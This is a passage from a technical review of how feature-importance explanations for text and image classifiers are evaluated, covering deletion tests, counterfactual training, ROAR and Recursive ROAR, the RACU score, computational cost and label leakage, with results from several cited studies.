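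Marginalising was regularly more than 10 points worse than the best method, which is surprising because it produces the most natural-looking texts. Part of the gap comes from the design of the experiment. For the other four methods, Hase and colleagues removed ten random selections of words from each text and took the majority prediction. Marginalising takes over ten times as long, so they used only one selection. The majority vote drew on much more of the text, because with 80% of the tokens removed, a given token has about an 89% chance of remaining in at least one of ten reduced texts, but only a 20% chance of remaining in a single one.

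Accuracy is also an imperfect measure of how familiar a text is to the classifier. If the language model completes "The movie is …" with "terrible" in a positive review, the sentence is ordinary but suggests the wrong label. The classifier may then predict that label because it interpreted the sentence correctly. The experiment is good evidence for preferring mask tokens or the attention mask to zero vectors, but weak evidence against marginalising.

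### Counterfactual training

A better replacement reduces the problem without removing its source, which is that the model never learned to handle missing words. Hase and colleagues address this with counterfactual training. Each training batch contains every text twice, once whole and once with only a random 5%, 10%, 20% or 50% of its tokens. Both versions have the same label. For a classifier with 10,000 training texts, this means 20,000 forward and backward passes per round of training instead of 10,000. (Other remedies train new models for the evaluation alone, or fine-tune one model on masked texts.)

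Hase and colleagues defend labeling a fragment such as "The is . I it" as positive. They argue that a good model will learn how likely each label is given the words that remain. Such fragments come from both positive and negative reviews, so the model should learn to be unsure about them.

The words deleted in training are random, whereas an evaluator deletes the words that an importance measure ranks highest. Training on real explanations would match the test more closely, but it could multiply the number of forward passes by up to 1,000. Hase and colleagues tried using real explanations only in the last round of training. This still took a lot of computation, and the explanations kept changing as the model changed. The resulting models also sometimes scored much like ordinary ones, which suggested that they were less robust to missing words.

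Counterfactual training lowered accuracy on whole texts by an average of only 0.7 points across six datasets. The results ranged from a gain of 0.06 points on the fact-checking dataset FEVER to a loss of 1.46 on Evidence Inference, a collection of clinical trial reports. With BERT on SNLI, counterfactual training raised accuracy on texts with missing words by as much as 22.9 points. It also removed nearly all the differences between the four replacement methods that were retested (marginalising was left out because of the computation it requires). The only significant difference left was 2.23 points, between the attention mask and zero vectors with 80% of the tokens removed.

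### Why lower scores can be more trustworthy

Explanations of the counterfactually trained models often scored worse. The table gives comprehensiveness, in percentage points of confidence, for explanations found by random search, which tries many random sets of words for each text and keeps the one with the best score. The last four datasets contain longer documents paired with a question or claim.

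| Dataset | Ordinary BERT | BERT after counterfactual training | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI | 87.36 | 84.63 | −2.73 |
| SST-2 | 56.11 | 48.98 | −7.13 |
| BoolQ | 55.78 | 31.62 | −24.16 |
| Evidence Inference | 42.81 | 26.48 | −16.33 |
| MultiRC | 35.29 | 22.19 | −13.10 |
| FEVER | 32.47 | 18.84 | −13.63 |

The lower scores are more trustworthy because they are harder to get by accident. An ordinary model can react erratically to texts with gaps. Among many altered versions of a text, some will happen to push its confidence close to 0 or 1, and a search for the best score will pick those, even if the chosen words were not the basis for its prediction. A model trained on texts with gaps has learned what such texts tend to mean, so a large fall in its confidence is better evidence that the missing words mattered.

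On SNLI, for example, Hase and colleagues averaged sufficiency over fragments that keep 5%, 10%, 20% and 50% of the tokens. SNLI texts have about 24 tokens, so the smallest fragments contain only two, which is seldom enough to tell whether one sentence follows from another. Yet with ordinary models, random search reached a sufficiency of −1.54 points, so on average the models were slightly more confident about the fragments than about the full sentence pairs. After counterfactual training, sufficiency was 15.38 points, which is more believable for texts that had lost at least half their words. Sufficiency changed much less on the other datasets.

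The differences in the table do not directly measure error, though. Hase and colleagues argue that counterfactual training produces a different model. That model may have learned to rely on more words, so removing any one set would really matter less. The experiment cannot separate this effect from the loss of accidental high scores. It does support their warning against preferring ordinary models because they seem easier to explain.

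Counterfactual training also has to happen before deployment, so it cannot help someone check an existing classifier. Sridhar and colleagues propose MCal, a correction that needs less computation and adjusts the classifier's outputs without changing the classifier itself. If z is the list of raw class scores, MCal replaces it with Wz + b. The evaluator fits W and b so that the corrected prediction for an input with missing words matches the original prediction for the whole input. For a classifier with two classes, W and b contain only six numbers in total, and the evaluator can fit a separate set for each removal level.

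Across medical images, exam questions and tables of patient data, MCal reduced missingness bias, often by more than fine-tuning on altered inputs did. The text experiments used the language model Llama-3.1-8B and replaced words with the string "UNKWORDS". The evidence that MCal also improves explanations comes from brain scans, where LIME and a related method, SHAP, scored better on sufficiency after the correction. But MCal trains the outputs to keep the original prediction when parts of the input are missing, which is also what sufficiency measures, so some improvement would be likely even if the explanations had not become more faithful.

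### When random search beats LIME

An evaluator who wants a high score can skip importance measures and search directly for the words that score best. Hase and colleagues compared several such searches with LIME on five datasets, each with ordinary and counterfactually trained BERT models. Random search had better sufficiency than LIME in 9 of the 10 comparisons, by up to 21.5 points. The exception was Evidence Inference after counterfactual training. LIME had better comprehensiveness in 7 of the 10.

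This result does not mean that LIME was worse than chance. A random baseline picks one set of words at random, while random search tests up to 1,000 sets and keeps the one that scores best. Random search also selects words using the same score as the evaluation, whereas LIME fits a general model of how words affect the prediction.

In the comparison, LIME used 1,000 passes to produce one ranking for all four removal levels, while random search used 1,000 passes at each level. In a stricter comparison, random search had 250 passes per level, or 1,000 in total. It still had better sufficiency than LIME in 7 of the same 10 cases, but LIME had better comprehensiveness in 8.

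Parallel local search was the only method that consistently beat random search. It starts from ten random sets of words and repeatedly swaps a chosen word for another, keeping the change if the score improves. Its largest gain over random search was 17 points of comprehensiveness, for ordinary models on BoolQ. On short texts, random search was already close to optimal. Hase and colleagues could test every possible set of words for the 500 shortest SST-2 texts. With ordinary models, the best possible comprehensiveness was 56.29, compared with 56.11 for random search and 52.42 for LIME.

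Hase and colleagues recommend parallel local search on counterfactually trained models, because they see little reason not to optimise a score once the inputs are familiar to the model. De Cao and colleagues had objected to searching for explanations by optimising a score. Their example is a model that decides whether a sequence contains more 8s than 1s. A search for a small sufficient set can return a single 8, because the model gives the same answer for that 8 alone. This hides the fact that the model counted all the digits. Hase and colleagues reply that the search met its objective, and that anyone dissatisfied with the result should change the objective.

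That reply supports using search but weakens the case for sufficiency, because even with a perfect search and familiar inputs, the best-scoring words may be only a fraction of the words the model used.

### What recent evaluations use

Recent papers use different replacement methods. *Attention Consistency for LLMs Explanation* (2025) hides words with the attention mask, because deleting them would shift the positions of the other words and require tokenizing the text again. *Tracing the Evidence* (2026), which tests models that read both images and text, replaces words in the question with padding tokens and blurs regions of the image.

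Joshi, Mukherjee and Utyuzhnikov (2026), in *DMDINTEL*, replace the top-ranked words with whitespace in the inputs to three fine-tuned language models. Their main results use only this replacement method, although the importance measures sometimes differ only slightly. For negative reviews and a Llama model with 3 billion parameters, accuracy fell by 12.18%, 12.57% and 13.68% for the three measures they compared. Hase and colleagues found larger gaps than these between replacement methods, though on older models and with random words. A different replacement could plausibly change the order of the three measures.

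Shilpika, Graziani and colleagues (2026) state in *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* that deletion results depend on how the evaluator removes tokens, and that comparisons should use identical removals. They use replacement throughout, but do not test how another choice would affect their results. Identical removals make a comparison fairer, but the result can still depend on the removal method, since one replacement may suit some importance measures better than others.

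Shilpika and colleagues' own importance measure doesn't use a placeholder. It marginalises over the missing token by averaging across every token in the model's vocabulary, rather than a sample of a few likely words, and weights each by the probability the model assigns it in that context. They acknowledge that this takes many more GPU hours.

Ranjbar-Noiey and Parde (2026), in *Behind the [MASK]*, address the problem most directly. They masked words in transcripts of picture descriptions that BERT-based models used to detect dementia. For a standard BERT classifier, masking the 5% of tokens ranked most important lowered the predicted probability of dementia by 0.026 on average, but masking the top 50% lowered it by only 0.007. The lower-ranked words may have counted against dementia, or heavy masking may have pushed the classifier towards that diagnosis. The gap may also be noise, since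 there were only 48 test transcripts and results differed widely between seeds. They warn that results at 50% may mix the importance of the words with the effect of unfamiliar input, and they treat that level as a stress test. They do not compare replacement methods either.

Comparing two replacements for deleted words would take little computation for a classifier. In the common job of 1,000 test texts, repeating comprehensiveness with a second replacement adds 18,000 forward passes, half of them for a new random baseline. Marginalising over ten completed texts would take 90,000 classifier passes for comprehensiveness alone, plus the passes of the language model that fills the gaps. If two importance measures swap ranks when deleted words are replaced with a mask token instead of whitespace, the evaluator has no good grounds for calling either one more faithful.

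## Removing words and training a new model

Retraining-based metrics avoid the problem of unfamiliar inputs by training a new classifier on texts with words missing. Hooker and colleagues introduced the original one, ROAR, for images. For a text classifier, it works as follows:

1. Train a classifier on the original texts and measure its accuracy on the test set.
2. Compute an importance score for every token in the training and test texts.
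3. In each text, replace the top 10% of tokens with the mask token.
4. Train a new classifier on the masked training texts and measure its accuracy on the masked test texts.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4 at 20%, 30% and so on up to 100%, each time using the original texts and the original scores.
6. Repeat steps 3 to 5 with tokens chosen at random.

Each new classifier starts from the same point as the original one, which for RoBERTa is the pretrained model. Two training runs on the same data give slightly different results, so Hooker and colleagues trained five classifiers for every setting and averaged their accuracy. An importance measure does well if accuracy falls faster than with random removal.

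A fall in accuracy after retraining is easier to interpret than one in a deletion test, because the new classifier could learn from everything that remained. If accuracy falls, Hooker and colleagues consider it very likely that the removed inputs were informative to the original model. If it does not fall, the original model may not have used the removed inputs, in which case the ranking was poor, or the same information may be available elsewhere in the input.

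They tested the procedure on an artificial task with 16 features, of which only four carry information about the label:

x = az/10 + dη + ε/10, with y = 1 if z > 0

Here x is the list of features, y is the label, and z, η and ε are random numbers. The fixed list a is zero except in its first four places, so only the first four features depend on z. The fixed list d spreads the irrelevant number η over all 16. Hooker and colleagues then removed features in the worst order, with the 12 uninformative ones first. Without retraining, accuracy fell early, as it would with a good ranking. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until 75% of the features were gone and they began removing the informative ones.

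### Most methods did no better than chance on images

The main experiment used three collections of photographs and one type of network, ResNet-50. Hooker and colleagues tested three basic importance measures: gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation, which blocks negative values as it passes gradients back through the network. They also tested methods that combine the scores from 15 noisy copies of each image. SmoothGrad averages these scores, SmoothGrad-Squared squares them before averaging, and VarGrad takes their variance. One control was an edge detector that does not use the classifier.

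The table gives the percent accuracy on ImageNet after retraining. Lower accuracy means the importance measure is better. The classifier's accuracy on unaltered images was 76.68%.

| Pixels removed by | 10% removed | 50% removed | 90% removed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Random choice | 72.65 | 69.13 | 63.53 |
| Edge detector | 72.89 | 71.61 | 65.94 |
| Gradient | 72.94 | 70.97 | 66.75 |
| Integrated gradients | 73.17 | 72.03 | 68.20 |
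| Guided backpropagation | 72.29 | 71.18 | 70.38 |
| SmoothGrad-Squared with gradient | 69.35 | 41.55 | 11.09 |
| VarGrad with gradient | 69.24 | 39.23 | 10.41 |

Hooker and colleagues describe the three basic methods as worse than random removal at every level. Their full results support this except at 10% removal, where guided backpropagation did slightly better than random on all three datasets, by 0.36 to 1.64 points. The basic methods fell furthest behind random removal at 90%. Plain SmoothGrad mostly did no better than the basic methods, although it takes 15 times as much computation. Only SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad clearly beat random removal.

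Gradients and integrated gradients did worse than random removal. An uninformative ranking should do about as well as random removal, so this result doesn't show that the two methods carry no information about a classifier. Something about how they chose pixels must have left the new classifiers with more usable information than a random choice did.

Cai, Ardoin and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Explanation Evaluation under the Retraining Scheme*, reproduced the result on three smaller image datasets and attributed it to the sign of the scores. When they removed 90% of the pixels at random, a network that recognises handwritten digits reached 78.6% accuracy after retraining. When they instead removed the 90% of pixels with the highest integrated gradients scores, it reached 97.0%.

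For example, suppose the word "slow" appears in 300 negative reviews and 100 positive ones. In the negative reviews, it supports the prediction, gets a high score and is removed. In the positive reviews, it counts against the prediction, gets a negative score and stays. All the remaining occurrences are in positive reviews, so the new classifier can learn that "slow" always indicates a positive review. This is a form of label leakage, in which the pattern of removed tokens reveals the label.

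Ranking words by the absolute value of their scores would remove "slow" from both kinds of review. Hooker and colleagues in effect tried this when they squared the scores of the three basic methods, which brought them all slightly above random removal. The sign can therefore explain why these methods had done worse than random removal, but not why SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad did so much better, since squaring alone brought only a small gain.

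Redundancy may explain the rest. Hooker and colleagues noticed that SmoothGrad-Squared and VarGrad appeared to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. If a measure removes scattered pixels from a bird, a new classifier can still recognise the bird from the remaining pixels.

Their results for the reverse test, which keeps the top-ranked pixels and removes the rest, are consistent with this. With 10% of the pixels kept, classifiers trained on the pixels VarGrad ranked highest reached 53.38% accuracy, compared with 63.60% for randomly chosen pixels and 71.03% for guided backpropagation. VarGrad was the worst of the three on this test, although it was the best of them when the top-ranked pixels were removed. A compact patch probably contains fewer separate clues than the same number of pixels spread across the image. Comprehensiveness and sufficiency scores for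 the same explanation can conflict for similar reasons, and retraining does not resolve the conflict.

Cai and colleagues prefer the version that keeps the top-ranked features, partly because it ranks integrated gradients above two other gradient methods, as theory predicts. This is weak support, because such a metric should help test whether integrated gradients deserves its theoretical reputation. Integrated gradients' lead was also very small on one of the three datasets, at 83.86% accuracy against 83.45%.

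### When another word gives the same answer

Redundant words are a problem for retraining too. If the original classifier relies on "great" in "The movie is great . I really liked it .", a faithful measure ranks "great" first and ROAR masks it. The new classifier then learns to use "liked", so accuracy does not fall.

This effect can cause worse problems than hiding a fall in accuracy. For example, a dataset might contain equal numbers of positive and negative reviews, all following the same ten-token pattern: "The movie is great . I really liked it ." or "The movie is awful . I really hated it ." Either sentiment word is enough to identify the label. The original classifier relies mostly on "great" or "awful", gives slight weight to the neutral words and ignores "liked" or "hated", so a faithful ranking must put the words in that order.

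Under ROAR, "liked" is the last token removed, so accuracy stays at 100% through 90% removal. Random removal lowers accuracy more. Removing k of the ten tokens at random deletes both sentiment words in k(k − 1)/90 of the reviews, and the retrained classifier has to guess on those. Its accuracy is 88.9% at 50% removal and 60% at 90%. An accurate explanation of the original classifier therefore scores worse than a random ranking.

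A reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper raised a practical version of this problem. Suppose a classifier has learned to recognise digits from marks in the corner of each image. A faithful importance measure would highlight only those marks. The reviewer asked whether ROAR would score the faithful measure lower than one that also highlights the digits. It would, by the same reasoning as for the reviews, because a new classifier can learn from the digits once the marks are gone. An evaluator who picked the measure with the better score would be less likely to discover that the original classifier relies on the marks.

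Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that accuracy may not fall until a whole set of redundant features is removed. They suggest testing many removal levels and looking for a sudden drop, which helps if the redundant features are close together in the ranking. But in the example of the two sentiment words, accuracy drops only at 100% removal, as it does for every ranking.

### Recomputing importance after each round

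The supplement to Hooker and colleagues' paper describes a better solution, which is to compute importance again after each retraining. It illustrates the problem with a simple classifier that outputs yes if either of two features, A or D, is present. Such a classifier may use only one of them, and ROAR can then rate a random ranking above the best possible one. Hooker and colleagues did not try the solution because they considered it unnecessary for deep networks and too demanding at the scale of their experiments.

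Madsen and colleagues adopted the idea for text under the name Recursive ROAR:

1. Train a classifier on the original texts.
2. Use it to score every token, and mask the top 10% in each text.
3. Train a new classifier on the masked texts and measure its accuracy.
4. Use the new classifier to score the tokens that are left, and mask the highest-scoring ones until 20% of the text is masked.
5. Continue in this way, training and scoring again after each further 10%, until every token is masked.

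The two procedures are identical at the 10% level and can differ from 20% onwards. In the example, both mask "great" in the first round. The new classifier has to rely on "liked", so a faithful measure now ranks "liked" first, and Recursive ROAR masks it in the second round. Accuracy drops to 50% once two of the ten tokens are masked.

| Tokens removed | Random | Faithful measure under ROAR | Faithful measure under Recursive ROAR |
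|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 20% | 98.9% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 88.9% | 100% | 50% |
| 90% | 60% | 100% | 50% |

Madsen and colleagues checked the recursive version on the artificial task with 16 features, which suits this purpose because the four informative features are known. Once those are removed, nothing left in the data depends on the label, so a retrained model cannot do better than guessing. With a perfect ranking, accuracy should fall to that level at 25% removal.

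A harder variant of the task shows the benefit of recomputing the scores. Suppose that the four informative features are exact copies of each other and that the classifier uses only one of them. A faithful measure gives that one a high score and the other 15 a score of zero. If ROAR breaks ties at random, removing four features eliminates all the copies in only 1 case out of 455, compared with 1 in 1,820 for random removal, so the two are almost impossible to tell apart by accuracy. Recursive ROAR recomputes the scores after removing each feature, so it eliminates one copy per round and all four in four rounds.

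The size of the steps matters, however. A step of 10% removes one token from a text of ten tokens, but 20 from a text of 200, all according to a single ranking. If the classifier relied on only five of those 20, tiny differences in score determine which other 15 are removed. Redundant words can still survive this, although they can still be identified in the next round. Smaller steps would reduce the problem but require more rounds of training.

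Recomputing the scores also means that, after the first round, they describe new classifiers rather than the one whose predictions needed explaining. Recursive ROAR therefore tests repeated use of an importance measure rather than one fixed set of explanations.

### One number for the whole curve

ROAR produces a curve of accuracy against removal level. Another reviewer of Hooker and colleagues' paper suggested summarizing the curve by the area under it, which loses some detail. Recent papers still do this. *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution* (2026) reports that its method gives the lowest area on CIFAR-10, a collection of small images, and that accuracy falls to about 30% at 50% removal.

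*AGOP-IxG* (2026) uses the area between 0% and 50% removal for tables, such as records of credit card customers. It averages the importance scores over all training records to get one ranking of the columns, then replaces the top columns with their average values. A single ranking makes sense for a table because a column means the same thing in every row, but it would not work for text, where the fourth token may be "great" in one review and "the" in the next.

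A plain area is hard to compare across datasets. It depends on how accurate the classifier was at the start, how quickly any loss of words hurts it, and how accurate it is with nothing left to read. To correct for these differences, Madsen and colleagues propose the relative area between curves, or RACU:

RACU = (area between the random curve and the measure's curve) / (area between the random curve and accuracy at 100% removal)

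In the numerator, any area where the measure's curve lies above the random curve counts as negative. The denominator is the area that random removal leaves available. A score of 0% means the measure did no better than chance overall, and a negative score means it did worse.

Suppose an evaluator tests only three levels:

| Tokens removed | Random | Measure | Random minus measure | Random minus accuracy at 100% |
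|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 90 | 90 | 0 | 40 |
| 50% | 70 | 55 | 15 | 20 |
| 100% | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 |

Joining the points with straight lines splits each area into two parts, each half a unit wide. The area between the two curves is 0.5 × (0 + 15)/2 + 0.5 × (15 + 0)/2 = 7.5. The available area is 0.5 × (40 + 20)/2 + 0.5 × (20 + 0)/2 = 20. RACU is therefore 7.5/20, or 37.5%.

This is a better score than it appears. If the measure had brought accuracy all the way down to 50 at the middle level, RACU would still have been only 50%, because both curves have to start at the same point. With steps of 10%, the curves can separate much earlier and higher scores are possible. (RACU can even exceed 100% if the measure's curve falls below the accuracy at full removal, as happened in Madsen and colleagues' later work.)

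For the dataset of ten-token reviews, with steps of 10%, the faithful measure has a RACU of −39% under ROAR and 78% under Recursive ROAR. The original classifier, its explanations and the texts are the same in both cases, which differ only in whether importance is recomputed.

### The same measure on two models

Madsen and colleagues applied Recursive ROAR to four importance measures: attention, gradient, integrated gradients, and input times gradient, which multiplies each gradient by the token's numerical representation. They used two datasets of film reviews, two of hospital records, the sentence pairs of SNLI, and three datasets from bAbI, a collection of short artificial stories with questions about them. The models were RoBERTa and a BiLSTM, an older type of network that reads a text one token at a time in both directions.

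The results for integrated gradients on SNLI differ between the two models. For RoBERTa, RACU was 56.7%, so masking the top-ranked tokens removed over half of the available area. For the BiLSTM, it was −13.9%, so masking those tokens reduced performance less than masking random ones. Whether an evaluator who tested only one model would have recommended integrated gradients for SNLI therefore depends on which model they tested.

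The negative score needs the same caution as the image results. A ranking unrelated to the model should score near zero, so −13.9% suggests that something other than a lack of information, possibly label leakage, affected the score. The score is still a good reason not to rely on integrated gradients for that model, but it does not measure how inaccurate the explanations were.

Accuracy on SNLI is also high at 100% masking. The dataset has three classes of about equal size, so a classifier with no information about the input would be right about a third of the time. Accuracy above that must come from clues that masking leaves in place, such as the length of a text or any part of the input that was not masked. These clues limit how far even a perfect ranking can lower accuracy.

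RACU allows for this by measuring from the accuracy at 100% masking, but when that accuracy is high, small differences between training runs can change the score a lot. Suppose random removal takes accuracy from 90 to 85 to 80 at the three levels, instead of from 90 to 70 to 50. A gap of 3 points at the middle level then gives a RACU of 30%, which would require a gap of 12 points in the earlier example. This sensitivity is a good reason to use several seeds, as Madsen and colleagues did with five. Chance variation seems unlikely to account for a difference as large as the one between the BiLSTM and RoBERTa.

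Integrated gradients also failed on bAbI-3, in which the answer depends on three facts from the story. Redundancy is a less convincing explanation here than for film reviews, because a reader who misses one of the facts usually cannot recover it from another sentence. But random masking also soon hides one of the facts, so a good ranking may have little room to do better. Either way, a high score on SNLI does not guarantee a high score on a different task.

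Madsen and colleagues conclude that the faithfulness of an importance measure depends on both the model and the task. They point out that this contradicts earlier evaluations of image classifiers and of attention, which tended to draw general conclusions. Hooker and colleagues, for instance, found remarkably consistent results across three image datasets, but they used only ResNet-50, so their experiment could not have revealed a difference between models.

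Later evidence from images supports the conclusion about models. Cai and colleagues tested integrated gradients on ImageNet with two networks, using a lighter form of retraining. The method worked on ResNet-50 but was almost indistinguishable from random removal on SwinT, a network with a more recent design. They suggest several causes, including that the effects of two features can cancel out. For the function (x₁ − x₂)², integrated gradients explains the output at (1, 1) by following a straight line from (0, 0). The two features are equal all along this line, so every gradient on it is zero and both features get a score of zero, although changing either one alone would change the output. How often this happens depends on how a network combines its inputs, which could plausibly explain why the same method succeeds on one model and fails on another.

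A published score for RoBERTa on SNLI is not enough to choose an importance measure for a different model that classifies hospital records. The evaluation has to use the model and data in question, so the computation it requires matters more.

### A hundred training runs

In the common job of 10,000 training texts and 1,000 test texts, with nine removal levels and five seeds, evaluating the first importance measure takes 100 training runs:

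- 45 runs for the measure, one for each level and seed.
- 45 runs for random removal.
- 10 runs at 0% and 100%, which the measure and the random baseline share because the texts are identical.

Each additional measure takes 45 more runs, since the baseline and the end points stay the same. Comparing four measures on one dataset with one model takes 235 runs.

Both versions need the same number of training runs, but Recursive ROAR computes importance more often. ROAR scores each of the 11,000 texts once per seed, for a total of 55,000 computations. Recursive ROAR scores them again before each of the nine levels, for a total of 495,000. The last step, to 100%, needs no scores because it masks everything that is left.

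| For one importance measure | ROAR | Recursive ROAR |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs, including the random baseline | 100 | 100 |
| Texts scored for importance | 55,000 | 495,000 |
| Forward passes for attention scores | 55,000 | 495,000 |
| Forward passes for integrated gradients, 50 steps | 2.75 million | 24.75 million |
| Training runs that must follow one another | 2 | 10 |

If each of the 100 training runs goes through its 10,000 texts three times, the runs take 3 million forward passes and 3 million backward passes in total. Computing comprehensiveness with one random ordering takes 19,000 forward passes on the same test set. Training alone therefore takes more than 150 times as many forward passes, plus the backward passes.

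The importance measure determines whether the recursive version takes much longer than ROAR. With attention, scoring adds little computation to training, and the total number of forward passes rises by about 14%. With integrated gradients, scoring takes far more computation than training, and the total rises nearly fivefold.

Recursive ROAR also takes longer to finish than ROAR. Once ROAR has its importance scores, an evaluator with enough computers can train the classifiers for all removal levels at once. Recursive ROAR cannot start the 20% level until the classifier for the 10% level is trained, so its ten training runs must happen one after another. Different seeds and importance measures can still run in parallel.

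Retraining takes a prohibitive amount of computation on large datasets. Hooker and colleagues created 540 altered image datasets across their removing and keeping tests and trained five classifiers on each, for a total of 2,700 training runs. The original ImageNet training set alone has nearly 1.3 million images. Sarpong and Commey call this type of metric one of the more defensible because it controls for unfamiliar inputs, but note that the computation it requires has limited it to small-scale use.

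Retraining takes a lot of computation and produces a score for an importance measure on a whole dataset. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a systematic review of ways to evaluate explanations, points out that retraining does not directly assess the explanation of a specific prediction. The method suits a developer choosing an importance measure for a classifier that will be used for years.

The simplest way to reduce the number of training runs is to use fewer levels. With three levels instead of nine, the first measure needs 40 runs instead of 100. This only makes the curve coarser for ROAR, but Recursive ROAR also has to remove more tokens based on each ranking, which brings back some of the redundancy problem that the recursion was meant to solve.

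Cai and colleagues save computation by adjusting the existing model instead of training a new one. The version that needs the least computation fine-tunes only the last layer, which turns the network's internal representation into class scores. They estimate that using 10% of the training data and 10% of the usual rounds of training reduces computation by a factor of 100. In the common job, the evaluator would need importance scores for only 1,000 training texts and the 1,000 test texts. Because the rest of the network doesn't change, the tested model also stays closer to the one being explained.

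However, a network that can change only its last layer adapts less well to missing inputs. On CIFAR-10 with a random 90% of the pixels removed, full retraining reached 63.3% accuracy, while adjusting the last layer reached only 19.1%. Random guessing among the ten classes would give 10%. The adjusted network failed to use most of the information that a new network could still use, so part of the problem with unfamiliar inputs had returned. Cai and colleagues tested their variants only on images, so an evaluator who wants to use them on text should first compare them with full retraining on a small dataset.

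## What retraining changes besides the missing words

Retraining puts texts with gaps in the classifier's training data, but it also replaces the classifier whose predictions needed explaining. The new classifier can learn from which words the evaluator chose to mask.

### One score for many models

ROAR scores explanations of one classifier using the accuracy of other, retrained classifiers. Madsen and colleagues acknowledge that it therefore cannot evaluate a specific trained model, only an architecture. *GANMEX* (2020), a paper on explanations that contrast two classes, describes ROAR as more of an indicator of how well a method finds the dataset's key features.

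Suppose two hospitals train the same architecture on the same records to detect diabetes, but with different random seeds. One classifier comes to rely on "insulin" and the other on "metformin", and the gradient method explains only the first accurately. A retraining-based metric gives the gradient method one average score, which may describe neither classifier. That score is good enough for a developer choosing an importance measure for a classifier that will be retrained every month, since next month's parameters don't exist yet, but not for an auditor checking the classifier that one hospital already uses. Even if the auditor took all the explanations from that classifier, the accuracy would still be measured on newly trained classifiers.

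The more the results vary between seeds, the less reliably their average predicts the result for another model. For integrated gradients on RoBERTa, the RACU on SNLI is 56.7%, with a 95% confidence interval from 55.6% to 57.7%. On bAbI-3, it is −27.9%, with an interval from −77.0% to −9.9%. These intervals describe the average over five seeds, and a single model can easily fall outside them, so they are a poorer guide to a single model than Madsen and colleagues suggest.

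### How masking "bad" reveals the label

Madsen and colleagues illustrate label leakage with the word "bad", which an importance measure might rank highly only in negative reviews. Suppose that in an invented dataset of 500 negative and 500 positive reviews, "bad" appears in 300 of the negative reviews and in 200 of the positive ones, in phrases such as "not bad at all". No other word carries any information about the label. The evaluator masks one word per review, and the position of the mask doesn't matter.

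| Where the evaluator masks "bad" | Reviews with "bad" visible | Reviews without it | Best possible accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nowhere | 300 negative, 200 positive | 200 negative, 300 positive | 60% |
| Negative reviews only | 200 positive | 500 negative, 300 positive | 70% |
| All reviews | None | 500 negative, 500 positive | 50% |

A visible "bad" now always means a positive review, so accuracy rises by ten points even though the importance measure correctly found the only informative word.

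The cause is the choice of label to explain. In benchmarks such as this one, the importance scores show which words support the correct label. The evaluator therefore uses the correct label to decide which words to mask in both the training and test texts, and the new classifier can infer the label from the masking.

Madsen and colleagues compute explanations for the correct label rather than the predicted one because otherwise the score would partly depend on how many mistakes the original classifier made. If that classifier wrongly calls a review positive because of "great", an explanation of its prediction ranks "great" first, and masking the word then helps the new classifier. The researchers admit that using the correct label makes the benchmark differ from practice, where nobody knows that label.

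Using the predicted label would prevent the leak in this example. The original classifier labels every review containing "bad" as negative, so the evaluator would mask the word in all 500 of them and accuracy would fall to 50%. More generally, *Don't be fooled* (Jethani, Saporta and Ranganath, 2023) proves that explanations computed without the correct label cannot, on average, make that label more predictable than the full input does. But the masking can still reveal what the original classifier predicted. If that classifier was 90% accurate, a new one that infers those predictions from the masks can also reach 90%, even if the remaining words contain no evidence of the correct label.

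A leak can also occur when the explanation is accurate. Cai and colleagues show that a feature can raise a classifier's raw score for the correct class and still correctly receive a negative importance score. Suppose a classifier sorts articles into cars, phones and cooking, and the raw scores for all three are equal. The word "battery" then adds 1 to the score for cars and 2 to the score for phones. When the scores are converted into probabilities, the probability of cars falls from 33% to 24%. An accurate measure therefore gives "battery" a negative score in an article about cars, so the evaluator leaves the word in that article but masks it in articles about phones.

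Madsen and colleagues found signs of leakage in text. With RoBERTa on bAbI-3, performance rose slightly at 60% masking, even though masking had removed information from the texts. Under ordinary ROAR, they also saw leakage for the BiLSTM on SNLI. They find it somewhat encouraging that most cases involved bAbI's artificial stories. However, a weaker leak would only slow the fall in accuracy, not reverse it, and the resulting curve would look the same as one from a mediocre ranking.

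Recursive ROAR can partly correct this problem. Once "bad" remains only in positive reviews, the next classifier relies on it. A faithful measure then ranks it first, and the evaluator masks it in the following round. But each round can also create new leaks through other words.

### Whether leakage can make a measure look better

Madsen and colleagues state that leakage can make an importance measure look less faithful than it is, but never more faithful. This is true when the evaluator removes the top-ranked words and compares one measure with random removal. Leaked information can only raise the best possible accuracy, and higher accuracy makes the measure look less faithful. Random masks do not depend on the label, so leakage doesn't change the baseline.

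This does not hold for comparisons between measures. In the example, the measure that finds "bad" gets 70% accuracy. A useless measure that ranks only neutral words highly leaves accuracy at 60%, so it gets the better score. Leakage puts the useless measure in first place without changing that measure's result.

The claim also fails when the evaluator keeps the top-ranked words and removes the rest, because high accuracy then counts in the measure's favour. Suppose a measure ranks the first half of every positive review highest and the second half of every negative one. A new classifier could reach 100% accuracy from the position of the masks, whatever the original classifier had used. The version that Cai and colleagues prefer can therefore make the opposite error and overrate a measure. In their experiment on handwritten digits, classifiers reached 98.99% accuracy from only the top 10%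 of pixels ranked by integrated gradients, compared with 99.04% on whole images, though leakage may account for some of that result.

Jethani and colleagues found evidence of this effect in text, using BERT to predict from hospital discharge summaries whether a patient would be readmitted within 30 days. They illustrate the risk with a note that a patient "denies chest pain". If an explanation leaves out "denies", the patient may appear to have an 80% chance of readmission instead of 55%. When they computed explanations for the correct label, several importance measures selected words that predicted that label better than the full summary did.

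Some of the improvement could have come from the evaluation model handling short inputs better than long ones. To check this, Jethani and colleagues tested explanation methods that do not use the correct label. These exceeded the full-text result by less, so leakage was probably the main cause. Their evaluation model was trained on randomly masked texts and could not have learned a code from the positions of the gaps, so the leak must have come from which words remained.

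When the explanations targeted the predicted label instead, the leakage-resistant methods had no clear advantage on the discharge summaries. LIME scored −0.614 and the better of the two new methods scored −0.618 (higher is better), with overlapping confidence intervals. Changing which label is explained may therefore matter more than changing the importance measure.

*Goodhart's Law Applies to NLP's Explanation Benchmarks* (2023) describes an attempt to exploit such a test. Its explanations of film reviews encoded the prediction by selecting tokens according to how strongly they were associated with each label. An evaluation model trained on randomly masked texts reached 83.7% accuracy with ten tokens per review and 92.5% with longer explanations. The test was supposed to detect encoded predictions but failed to detect these.

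### The pattern of the gaps

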